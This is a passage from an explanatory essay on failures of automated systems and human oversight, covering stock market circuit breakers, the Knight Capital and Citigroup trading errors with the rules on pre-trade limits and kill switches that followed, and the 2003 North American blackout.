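Missing share prices only partly explain the volatility. A fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, although all Nasdaq's shares had opened on time, and 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts. According to New York Stock Exchange figures published by Hedge Fund Alpha, the number of orders to trade at any available price was four times the daily average. In the opening minutes, offers close to the current price for exchange-traded products were down more than 90% from usual. Trading in funds would have been disrupted even without the halts,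 but the halts made it harder for buyers to tell which prices were too low.

The bands also failed to trigger pauses after some large falls. Shares in six of the 41 largest companies dropped more than 20% below Friday's close soon after opening, but trading was paused in only one of them. At the time, the bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading. The exchanges ended this doubling in February 2020.

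### China in January 2016

China introduced a market-wide trading halt in January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the year before. A fall of 5% triggered a first halt, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. Vereckey recounts in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the halt took effect on two of its first four days and that the authorities quickly abandoned it. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied those two days, 4 and 7 January, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*. They concluded that the halts had failed to stabilise the market and had delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

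The United States had a similar experience on 27 October 1997, when a 350-point (4.54%) fall in the Dow stopped trading for 30 minutes. After trading resumed, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were far too low, since the Dow had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945. Many in the industry also suspected that the second threshold had encouraged selling, because it was so close and reaching it would end trading for the day. Exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%.

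A trading halt gives people time to think, but what they decide depends on the rule. In China, trading paused when the market fell 5% and ended for the day if it fell 7%, so during a pause, an investor who might need cash that day had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed.

### March 2020

The US market-wide halt took effect four times in ten days in March 2020. The Working Group's figures for each day measure falls from the previous close.

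| Date | Halt began | Lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. It found that offers to buy and sell moved less from second to second after each reopening, and that every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. The group consisted of exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from trading firms and asset managers, so it was largely judging its members' own rules. It also couldn't compare these days with how they would have gone without halts. The first minutes of trading are usually the most volatile, so some of the calm after the three morning halts would probably have come anyway.

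Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told Vereckey that the market had shown "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as it approached the threshold and would probably have been fine without the halts. His view has some support, since the price bands had paused only four S&P 500 stocks in total before the four market-wide halts. But three of those halts came so early in the trading day that there was little time for more pauses.

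Some exchanges limited how far a fund's price could move in the auction that reopened trading after a pause, and extended the auction if the price went further. Funds on these exchanges were less likely to be paused again within half an hour than funds without such a limit. Nasdaq, which had not used extensions, later adopted them.

### The magnet effect

The strongest theoretical objection to halts is the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt and so help trigger it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this effect by comparing the same market with and without a halt.

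Investors in the model normally adjust their holdings as news arrives. During a halt they can't, so owning shares becomes riskier, and some investors want to hold fewer before trading stops. The price has to fall to attract buyers for those shares, which brings the threshold closer and gives others a reason to sell. Volatility rises as well, and this matters more than it might seem. For a price that moves at random with no overall direction, the chance of reaching a threshold within a given time is:

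chance = 2 × Φ(−distance to threshold ÷ typical move in that time)

Here the typical move is the standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve below x. If the market is one percentage point above the threshold and the typical move over the next few minutes is half a point, the chance of a halt is about 5%. With a typical move of one point, it is about 32%. Chen and colleagues use a more elaborate model, but this simple calculation shows how doubling volatility can make a halt several times more likely.

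The model was tested on E-Mini trading from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached the threshold for a trading halt, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading grew heavier and sharp falls became more likely. This fits the model, but a 6% fall in a day usually follows alarming news, which would produce much of the same pattern without any threshold.

The Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at the 7% or 13% threshold, based on how far prices fell. On 11 March 2020 the index fell as much as 6.07% before turning back, and on 16 March it fell as much as 12.18%. But a magnet effect could speed up selling near a threshold without always pulling the market down to it. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which the market has never reached.

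Studies differ on whether traders rushed to sell in the minutes before the halts. WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that price falls seemed to accelerate towards the threshold. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, which left little time for a rush. The 18 March halt was the only one that came after a long stretch of normal trading hours, and one day is too little evidence to settle the question.

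The magnet effect may also depend on the kind of limit. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) argues that China's daily price limits on individual shares calm trading, but these limits don't halt the whole market.

Halts also have a theoretical justification. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a market panic to a bank run, in which people rush to get out because they expect others to. A halt can interrupt such a run, but it is less useful when prices fall because companies have actually lost value, as they may have in March 2020.

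### Rules and discretion in 2026

Chen would rather have regulators look for direct signs that a market has stopped working than rely on price alone. This could avoid unnecessary halts, but traders would find it harder to predict when one was coming. Members of the industry task force that preceded the Working Group at first doubted that halts so soon after the opening were wise. After several halts, they came to value a simple rule that everyone knew. Winkelmann (2025) sees a drawback in that simplicity. He found that interruptions in E-Mini trading delayed the market's response to news and that prices then tended to overshoot.

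South Korea used its market-wide trading halt unusually often in 2026. The halt on 7 July was the sixth that year and the twelfth ever, according to India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026). The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported that the year's total had reached eight by 29 July, the latest after investors sold chip makers' shares over doubts about spending on AI. By Chen's reasoning, such frequent halts may mean that the 8% threshold is too tight for so volatile a market.

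Korea also suspends programs' sell orders for five minutes when index futures fall sharply, while other trading continues. This happened at 10:23 a.m. on 7 July, but the whole market still had to stop at 1:51 p.m. After an 8.01% fall on 4 March 2026, Thailand's exchange instead asked its members to suspend program trading from the reopening until the close, the news site MGR Online (2026) reported. Neither case shows whether the programs were making the fall worse.

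In the United States, the committee that runs the single-share bands concluded in its *LULD 2025 Annual Report* that the bands needed no further adjustment. It was already preparing for trading at night, when the existing bands don't apply. The SEC published a proposal for overnight bands in June 2026, received no public comments, and has since approved it. The new bands cover 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., and each exchange calculates them for the shares it lists, according to FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*. PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Add Safety Bands for After-Hours Stock Swings* (2026) gives 6 December 2026 as the expected start of the longer trading hours. The exchanges told the SEC that they would collect data on overnight trading during the first phase and then use it to propose new limits.

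## Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

An exchange's trading halt starts only after prices have moved. The firm sending a bad order can stop it sooner if its limits work or its staff notice in time. Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because its software kept trading for about 45 minutes while staff looked for the fault. In 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business approved a sale several thousand times larger than intended. Both firms' software followed fixed rules.

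### Old code on Knight's servers

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The main official account of its failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The failure began in Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other venues.

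The router still contained code for a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded for each customer, and the function stopped sending child orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg had no way to stop sending child orders, but this did no harm while it was switched off.

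The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order. Setting the flag to "yes" sent the order to the new programme if the server had the new code, but started Power Peg if the server had only the old code. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

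The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began sending emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 a group of Knight staff had received 97 of them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The wording may also have seemed harmless, since anyone who remembered Power Peg would have expected it to be disabled. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring these emails could have prevented the incident.

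### 45 minutes of trading

After the market opened, the seven updated servers handled customers' orders correctly. On the eighth server, each flagged order started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid sequence regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it had no link to pass this information to the router.

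Only 212 small customer orders went through the faulty code. The router turned them into millions of child orders (the SEC gives no exact figure), which led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. On average, each customer order led to trades in nearly 1.9 million shares, and the router completed about 1,500 trades a second.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, in 74 others. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million:

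$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute

Knight's loss averaged about $170,000 per second, though the final amount also depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares. Other traders gained or lost too. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading.

### How the staff responded

When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. Because the account collected positions from several sources, they couldn't quickly tell where the new position came from.

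Their main monitoring tool made this harder. It raised no alarms and showed positions only after trades had taken place. It also didn't show the position limits, so users had to remember them. When trading was heavy, the tool fell behind and its reports became inaccurate.

Knight left its technology team to find the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. The trouble had started on the new code's first day in use, and going back to the previous version is a common remedy for a bad software release. But only the new code had kept those seven servers from running Power Peg. Without it, flagged orders there set off the same runaway trading as on the eighth server. The SEC found that this made the problem worse but did not estimate how much of the loss it caused.

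Knight's response is direct evidence that people do not always improve matters when they step in. The team was competent enough to change seven servers during a crisis, but it acted on a wrong diagnosis. It could have disconnected the router without any diagnosis. Knight had no procedure for doing so, and the SEC held that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

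Disconnecting the router would have had a cost, since it alone handled 1% or more of US share trading and customers were relying on it. A simple calculation helps to weigh this cost against the danger:

expected cost of waiting = chance of a serious fault × minutes of delay × loss per minute

Suppose staff think there is only a one-in-ten chance that the software is out of control, and they need five minutes to find out. At Knight's average loss of $10.2 million a minute, the expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × 5 × $10.2 million, or about $5 million. They should disconnect the software unless a needless stop would cost more than that. Nobody at Knight could have known the rate of loss at 9:35 that morning, so firms have good reason to set their stopping rule in advance.

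### Why no limit stopped the router

The account in which Knight's unwanted positions collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could block an order. Knight's purchases and sales totaled about $6.65 billion, so its positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute. At that rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second.

Another control capped how far an order's price could be from the current market price. It did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 were such orders. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

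If Knight had linked the router to a firm-wide limit of $100 million, trading at the average pace would have stopped after about 40 seconds. If Knight had then lost about 7% of its position, as it actually did, the loss would have been around $7 million. Even a limit of $1 billion would have kept the loss to roughly $70 million. These are rough estimates, but the savings are large enough that more precise figures would make little difference.

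Knight had also had an earlier, less costly warning. In October 2011, one of its desks mistakenly kept using test data from a weekend drill when trading began on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

### A number in the wrong box at Citigroup

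Two UK regulators investigated Citigroup. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees whether large firms are safe and sound. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) agree on the main events.

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a client asked to sell futures on a worldwide share index. A Citigroup trader wanted to hedge part of the resulting risk by selling European shares worth $58 million. The spreadsheet tool that traders could use to put together such a basket of shares was unavailable, so at 8:54 the trader entered the sale directly into the order system. The form had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the second box. One unit was worth $7,684.40:

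58,000,000 × $7,684.40 ≈ $446 billion

Both regulators valued the basket at $444 billion, slightly less than the result of this multiplication. It contained orders in 349 stocks across 13 countries and was about 7,700 times the intended size.

The trader did check the value, but in only one field on the screen. That field normally showed the number of units multiplied by the previous day's closing price. Its price feed was not working that morning, so the program used −1 as the price. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale. Other fields showed the true total. If the program had left the field blank when the price was missing, the trader would have had a reason to look at them.

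### What was stopped and what was sold

Citigroup's order system had hard blocks, which traders could not override, and soft blocks, which they could override after seeing a warning. The table shows what happened to the basket at these and later controls, using the FCA's figures.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
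| Sent on to the electronic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected there because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Reached the execution algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The figures are consistent. Subtracting $163 billion from $189 billion leaves $26 billion, and subtracting the $1.4 billion already sold leaves $24.6 billion.

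The hard blocks applied to each stock order separately, with limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares. The average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion, which was below the $2 billion limit. In the basket the trader meant to create, the average order would have been worth about $166,000. The dollar limit was about 12,000 times that size, so it could catch only the largest orders in a mistaken basket.

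From 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a basket, set at $4 billion by 2022, but its London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled every order, and Citigroup introduced one in London 11 days after the error.

The trader's choice of execution algorithm limited the damage because the algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the rest of the day. According to the PRA, algorithms of this type base the size of each slice on the historical pattern of trading, whereas the fund company's program in the Flash Crash used the latest volume. In just under 14 minutes, Citigroup's algorithm sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received.

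That was still 24 times the amount the trader had meant to sell. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. The FCA said the sales coincided with this fall but did not say how much of it they caused. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million for each minute of trading.

### Why the trader could dismiss 711 warnings

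At 8:56, before any order left the system, a box appeared with 711 warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The PRA counted 65 hard-block warnings, and the rest were soft. The box did not separate the two kinds, and the trader could only override the soft warnings or cancel everything. The trader overrode the soft warnings with one click, without scrolling down.

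The most important warning, at the bottom of the list, concerned the basket's total value, which had a soft limit of $100 million. Because price data was missing, the warning showed only that the system could not find the total. Even someone who read the whole list would not have seen the figure of $444 billion.

The number of warnings was a sign of trouble, though. Many of them were about single orders above $50 million, and a basket worth $58 million in total could hardly contain several orders that large.

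Habit probably played a part. In November 2020 a trader on Citigroup's Delta One desk, the desk involved in the 2022 error, closed a warning box about a real problem. The trader said such boxes appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, Citigroup's internal auditors had found that nobody monitored whether traders had good reason to override soft limits in this order system. A trader at Citigroup could easily have come to believe that dismissing warnings was harmless, although experiments on ignored alerts can test the effect of habit more directly than these two incidents.

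Bad design only partly explains the error. After the trader overrode the warnings, a final confirmation box displayed, without any need to scroll, the number of orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion. A clearer list of warnings might have helped, but the trader clicked "OK" with the correct order of magnitude in plain view.

### Who noticed the mistake

Citigroup employed people to monitor trades in real time. The team responsible for orders from the bank's own desks was short-staffed, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year. On 2 May the team was on scheduled leave, and at 8:48 it handed its work to a desk that normally monitored clients' orders.

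Between 8:56:40 and 8:56:46, this covering desk received 284 alerts, each for an order worth more than $25 million. The alerts' grouping linked them to one trader, but the desk did not pass them on. When prices fell and clients asked why, the desk's staff phoned colleagues and searched the news, but did not connect the fall to the alerts on their own system.

A second team watched for disorderly trading in all of the firm's markets. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the sale ended, and sent a reminder four hours later.

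In the end the trader found the mistake, partly by luck. At 9:07 the trader opened a risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The trader expected a positive exposure of $1.075 billion but saw a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing rapidly. The sale stopped at 9:10:30, after several attempts to cancel it.

The trader recognised at a glance that the figure made no sense, which is a point in favour of human judgement. But this happened more than ten minutes after trading began, while the trader was checking something else, and only after two monitoring teams had failed.

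### What would have helped each firm

At Knight, people saw within minutes that something was wrong but had no prepared way to stop it. An extra approval step would have helped little, because the router was acting on ordinary customer orders that anyone would have approved. They needed a kill switch and someone with the authority to use it before the cause was clear.

At Citigroup, a trader approved the sale, but the approval step did not require the trader to look at the order's details. A kill switch was no use until somebody noticed the error. A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped the sale even if nobody had been paying attention.

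An earlier incident at Citigroup shows that stopping an automated system can also be slow, even when the stop works. In January 2021, the firm switched off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. A software bug also disabled the check for duplicate child orders. That May, the router began sending about 600 orders a second in a single stock. The exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m. Citigroup's technical staff got the trading desk's approval and cancelled the original order by 2:45, which immediately stopped the flow of orders.

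By then the router had produced 1,066,493 child orders. At 600 a second, that takes about half an hour, so the router had probably been running for more than ten minutes before the exchange noticed. Citigroup's monitors received no alert because the alert depended on the check that the bug had disabled. Staff who rely on a system's own controls to monitor it may not notice when those controls fail.

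Limits set in advance have weaknesses too. Citigroup's trading system suspended an order if the stock's price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, as the pandemic unsettled markets, staff raised this threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed it for the next two years, and on 2 May 2022 the system suspended only eight orders. Elsewhere in the firm, traders changed a limit on automated price quotes about 985 times without approval between January 2020 and February 2021, unaware that Citigroup's policy required it.

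### The US rule on limits before trading

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including when they trade with their own money. The rule requires a broker's systems to block orders that would take a customer or the firm itself past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that are clearly wrong in price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker must keep a written description of these controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

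Knight had been subject to the rule for more than a year when its router failed. Its compliance department had checked the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. This review mostly listed the controls Knight had and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so it could not reveal that a control was missing.

The chief executive's certificate of March 2012 was also flawed, because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error, so the signatures, like the trader's click ten years later, were evidence only of approval.

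Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. On 1 August, Knight had lost that amount about every 70 seconds on average.

### Kill switches and monitoring under RTS 6

In the EU, the detailed duties are in a set of technical standards known as RTS 6, made under the financial markets law MiFID II. The UK still assesses firms against its own version. According to the summary of the requirements in the FCA's notice on Citigroup, a firm that trades by algorithm must have:

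- limits before trading on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages its systems send
- a kill switch for all unexecuted orders
- real-time monitoring of all its trading for signs of disorder
- enough trained staff, including compliance staff who understand in general terms how the algorithms work and are in contact with the people who can use the kill switch.

The firm must also assess itself every year. These duties go further than the US rule because they provide for cases where a limit has failed and a person has to act. But they can't ensure that the person will notice the failure. Citigroup had monitoring teams and could cancel orders, yet it took nearly 14 minutes to do so.

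The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's case was its first enforcement action under its rules on algorithmic trading, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade limits, and many applied them on an internal server, so an order that breached them could not leave the firm. But some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for the limits. Some compliance staff understood the controls poorly, so they could do little to challenge the traders. Some firms' lists of algorithms did not name the people allowed to operate them.

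Some firms also tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions. The FCA asked two firms for formal assurances of improvement, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

These findings are fairly good news about the limits, but they come from a small sample of ten firms and don't cover how quickly staff would stop a system in an emergency. The FCA also worked largely from firms' own assessments, supported by documents, data and meetings, and Knight had also assessed itself favourably.

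In 2024 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, and national regulators examined the limits that firms place on orders before trading. The review was prompted by what ESMA called the 2022 flash crash in the Nordics, almost certainly the price fall on the day of Citigroup's error. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built such limits into their trading, but that their methods often differed and were not always robust.

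The briefing is not binding, but it addresses several weaknesses that the Citigroup case exposed. ESMA regards hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended, according to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm CMS. The consultancy Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* adds that ESMA expects firms to check orders cumulatively, so that splitting a large order into small ones doesn't get it past the limits. ESMA also advises firms to consider new tests whenever they change a threshold, an alert or how a kill switch works. A firm following that advice would have had to reconsider raising a limit from 5% to 15%.

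A firm that uses an outside company's algorithm remains responsible for the trading, and ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend or end it without that company's consent.

ESMA also rejected the argument that trading is not algorithmic if a person has to authorise each order, because an algorithm may still have set the price, timing or quantity. A firm therefore can't avoid the duties on limits, monitoring and kill switches by requiring a trader to approve each order.

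## The North American blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, the largest blackout in North American history cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. In northern Ohio that day, alarms failed silently, as they did at Citigroup in 2021, and misled grid operators.

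The operators worked for FirstEnergy, a utility that supplied Cleveland and Akron. They had about an hour in which they might have kept the trouble local, but for most of that hour they did not know that anything was seriously wrong. The blackout then spread across the region in seven minutes. The alarm program and the relays followed fixed rules.

### How the alarms failed

No operator can watch every reading from a large grid, so a program compares the readings with preset limits and raises an alarm when a line disconnects or a voltage drops too low. FirstEnergy's program raised its last valid alarm at 2:14 p.m. It then stalled while processing an event, and new readings piled up until they overflowed the program's memory buffers. Engineers later traced the stall to a race condition, a bug that appears only when two processes use the same data at the wrong moment.

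At 2:41 the server running the alarm program failed, and its work moved automatically to a backup. The backup took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Operators' screens normally refreshed every one to three seconds, but at times they now took as long as 59 seconds to refresh. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

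Both server failures triggered automatic pages to FirstEnergy's computer support staff, who did not tell the control room. By 3:08 the staff had restarted the main server. Its diagnostics showed every process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. They did not check with the operators, and they first heard about the missing alarms at 3:42, when an operator told them that nothing seemed to be updating.

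The support staff then discussed restarting the whole system but decided against it because the grid already looked precarious and the operators would have had even less information during the restart. A full restart early the next morning fixed the alarms.

### Why a silent failure is worse than a known one

FirstEnergy's control system did not alert operators when its alarms failed. Most of its other functions still worked, and it continued to collect accurate readings and send them to neighbouring control rooms. If the operators had known about the failure, they could have checked the screens one by one or asked a neighbouring control room to watch the grid for them. This would have been slow, but they had no reason to try it because they would also have seen no alarms if the grid had been running normally.

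The silence also gave operators a reason to doubt people who told them the truth. Take a made-up example in which a neighbour's phone call would, by itself, make an operator 90% sure that a line was out, which is odds of 9 to 1. A working alarm system misses one outage in 100 and never raises a false alarm. The operator hears no alarm, so:

odds that a line is out = 9 × chance of no alarm when a line is out

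| What the operator believes about the alarms | Chance that a line is out |
|---|---|
| They are working | 8% |
| There is a 5% chance that they have failed | 35% |
| They have failed | 90% |

An operator who fully trusts the alarms can reasonably dismiss the call, but even a small doubt about them makes dismissing it much less reasonable. FirstEnergy's staff had reason to doubt the alarms. One of them told investigators that it was not unusual for alarms to fail.

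American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, made the first warning call at 2:32. A line that the two companies shared had briefly disconnected five minutes earlier, but FirstEnergy's operator saw no sign of it. AEP called again at 3:19 to say that its own equipment had recorded the disconnection, and the operator replied that without an alarm he saw no problem. A minute later AEP itself decided to treat the record as a "fluke".

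From about 3:35, operators at power plants began to call FirstEnergy. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant reported a voltage spike and said he knew "something ain't right". FirstEnergy's operators began to suspect trouble but thought it was on somebody else's system. The Register (2004) attributes their response to trust in their own computers. Researchers have since tested this tendency in experiments.

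Poor communication made matters worse. The operators rarely told one another about the calls. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from the others, each operator kept a separate handwritten log, and the room had no wall map showing which lines were out. One log contains an entry marked 2:14 about the loss of alarms, although the operator may have written it later. If the operator wrote it at 2:14, they knew about the failure for an hour and a half while colleagues relied on the alarms.

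### The regional coordinator's model

A second organisation, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), should have caught the problem. It was the reliability coordinator for FirstEnergy, so it watched the wider region and could warn or direct the utilities in it. Its main tool was a state estimator, a program that combines readings with a mathematical model to calculate the flows and voltages across a grid. Another program then used the result to test whether losing any one line or generator would overload something else.

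At about 12:15 p.m. the estimator's results stopped matching the readings because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst turned off the estimator's automatic runs, which normally happened every five minutes, and corrected the model by about 1 p.m. He then forgot to turn them back on and went to lunch.

Nobody noticed until about 2:40. By then a tree had knocked out another line, in southern Ohio, and the model was wrong again. A MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the model that the line was in service. MISO did not have a working analysis until 3:41, and its tools returned to full automatic operation at 4:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

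MISO received signals that circuit breakers on FirstEnergy's grid had opened. Its software listed the breakers without naming the lines they belonged to, so staff had to look each one up and missed the important ones. The two organisations' computer problems had separate causes, but they overlapped for most of the time when either organisation could have helped the other.

### How each lost line burdened the rest

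At 1:31 p.m. a generator near Cleveland shut down, so the area had to bring in more power over its lines. The grid could still have survived the loss of any one line until 3:05, when Harding-Chamberlin, one of the 345-kilovolt lines that carried power into the Cleveland area, touched a tree and disconnected. The Hanna-Juniper line disconnected at 3:32 and the Star-South Canton line at 3:41, also because of trees.

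The Task Force said the lines failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall. Power lines heat up and sag when they carry more current, but Harding-Chamberlin was at only 44% of its rated load, Hanna-Juniper at 88% and Star-South Canton at 93% of its emergency rating. A tree-trimming crew saw Hanna-Juniper touch a tree, but the report that reached the control room at 3:45 named the wrong line. An operator could see power flowing on the line named in the report, which added to the confusion.

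In the following made-up example, four lines carry 1,000 megawatts to a city. Current divides according to how easily each line conducts it, here in the proportions 4:3:2:1. The last column shows how much demand operators would have to cut to bring the remaining lines within their limits.

| Lines lost | Flow on A (limit 500) | Flow on B (limit 450) | Flow on C (limit 400) | Flow on D (limit 200) | Load shedding needed |
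|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| A | – | 500 | 333 | 167 | 100 |
| A and B | – | – | 667 | 333 | 400 |
| A, B and C | – | – | – | 1,000 | 800 |

The example leaves out voltage and reactive power, but it shows why delay did so much harm in Ohio. An operator who acts after the first loss has to cut a tenth of the city's demand, but waiting for two more losses raises that to four-fifths.

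The loss of the Hanna-Juniper line raised the load on the Star-South Canton line from an estimated 82% of its normal rating to 120%. After Star-South Canton also failed, the power shifted to smaller 138-kilovolt lines. Sixteen of these eventually failed, which cut off about 600 megawatts of demand in and around Akron. One of them carried 160–180% of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree.

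### The hour in which people could act

After the first line failed at 3:05, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes under the rules to make its grid safe against another failure. The second line failed 26 minutes after the first. An operator who knew about the first failure and met the deadline might still have been too late to prevent the second, but would have had time to limit what followed.

The investigators used computer models to test whether load shedding would have helped. Cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before 3:41 might not have kept the Star-South Canton line in service, since it was already touching a tree. But according to the model, it would have prevented the later loss of the Sammis-Star line, which set off the wider blackout. After 3:41, a larger cut was needed. Cutting 1,500 megawatts would have reduced the load on Sammis-Star from 120% of its rating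 to 101% and brought the voltage back above the minimum the investigators considered appropriate.

The Task Force concludes that a cut of 1,500 megawatts at any time before the Sammis-Star line failed at 4:05:57 could have averted the blackout, but it also says that by 3:46 it may already have been too late. Alison Silverstein, who worked on the investigation, was more confident. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* quotes her as saying that with such a cut the event would have remained "a local Ohio problem".

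A cut of 1,500 megawatts would have disconnected about an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand. The blackout disconnected 61,800 megawatts. Counting only lost demand, the cut was worth making if it had more than about a 2.4% chance of preventing the blackout (1,500 ÷ 61,800). Uncertainty about whether it would work was therefore a poor reason not to try, but the operators would have needed to know that a blackout was coming.

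FirstEnergy's operators did not understand that their own grid was in trouble until about 3:45 p.m., when the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the grid. They never declared an emergency. The company had software that could test the effect of losing another line, but it did not run automatically, and staff did not use it that afternoon.

FirstEnergy's operators were also badly prepared to cut demand once they understood the problem. The company's plan for doing so was meant for power shortages, when a utility rotates outages among its customers, and much of it relied on sending people out to operate switches. The company had no automatic load shedding for low voltage. Its operators had no simulator training and had never experienced a major disturbance.

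Operators in other control rooms saw part of the danger but chose an ineffective remedy. At 3:35 AEP asked PJM, its own reliability coordinator, to relieve the Star-South Canton line by cutting scheduled power sales by 350 megawatts. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes, and these would have achieved little anyway because most of the power on the line was going to local customers.

At 3:56 p.m., PJM phoned FirstEnergy to say that the Sammis-Star line was overloaded. FirstEnergy could not confirm this, perhaps because the two used different ratings for the line. PJM's emergency limit was 1,076 megavolt-amperes (a unit that includes reactive power), while FirstEnergy's limit was 1,310, so a flow of 1,200 would have been an emergency for PJM but acceptable to FirstEnergy.

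Under the industry's rules, operators at FirstEnergy and MISO already had the authority and the duty to shed load, so lack of permission does not explain the failure. MISO's position was weaker because FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that gave MISO formal powers, but the Task Force held that MISO should have issued instructions anyway.

### The seven minutes left to automatic protection

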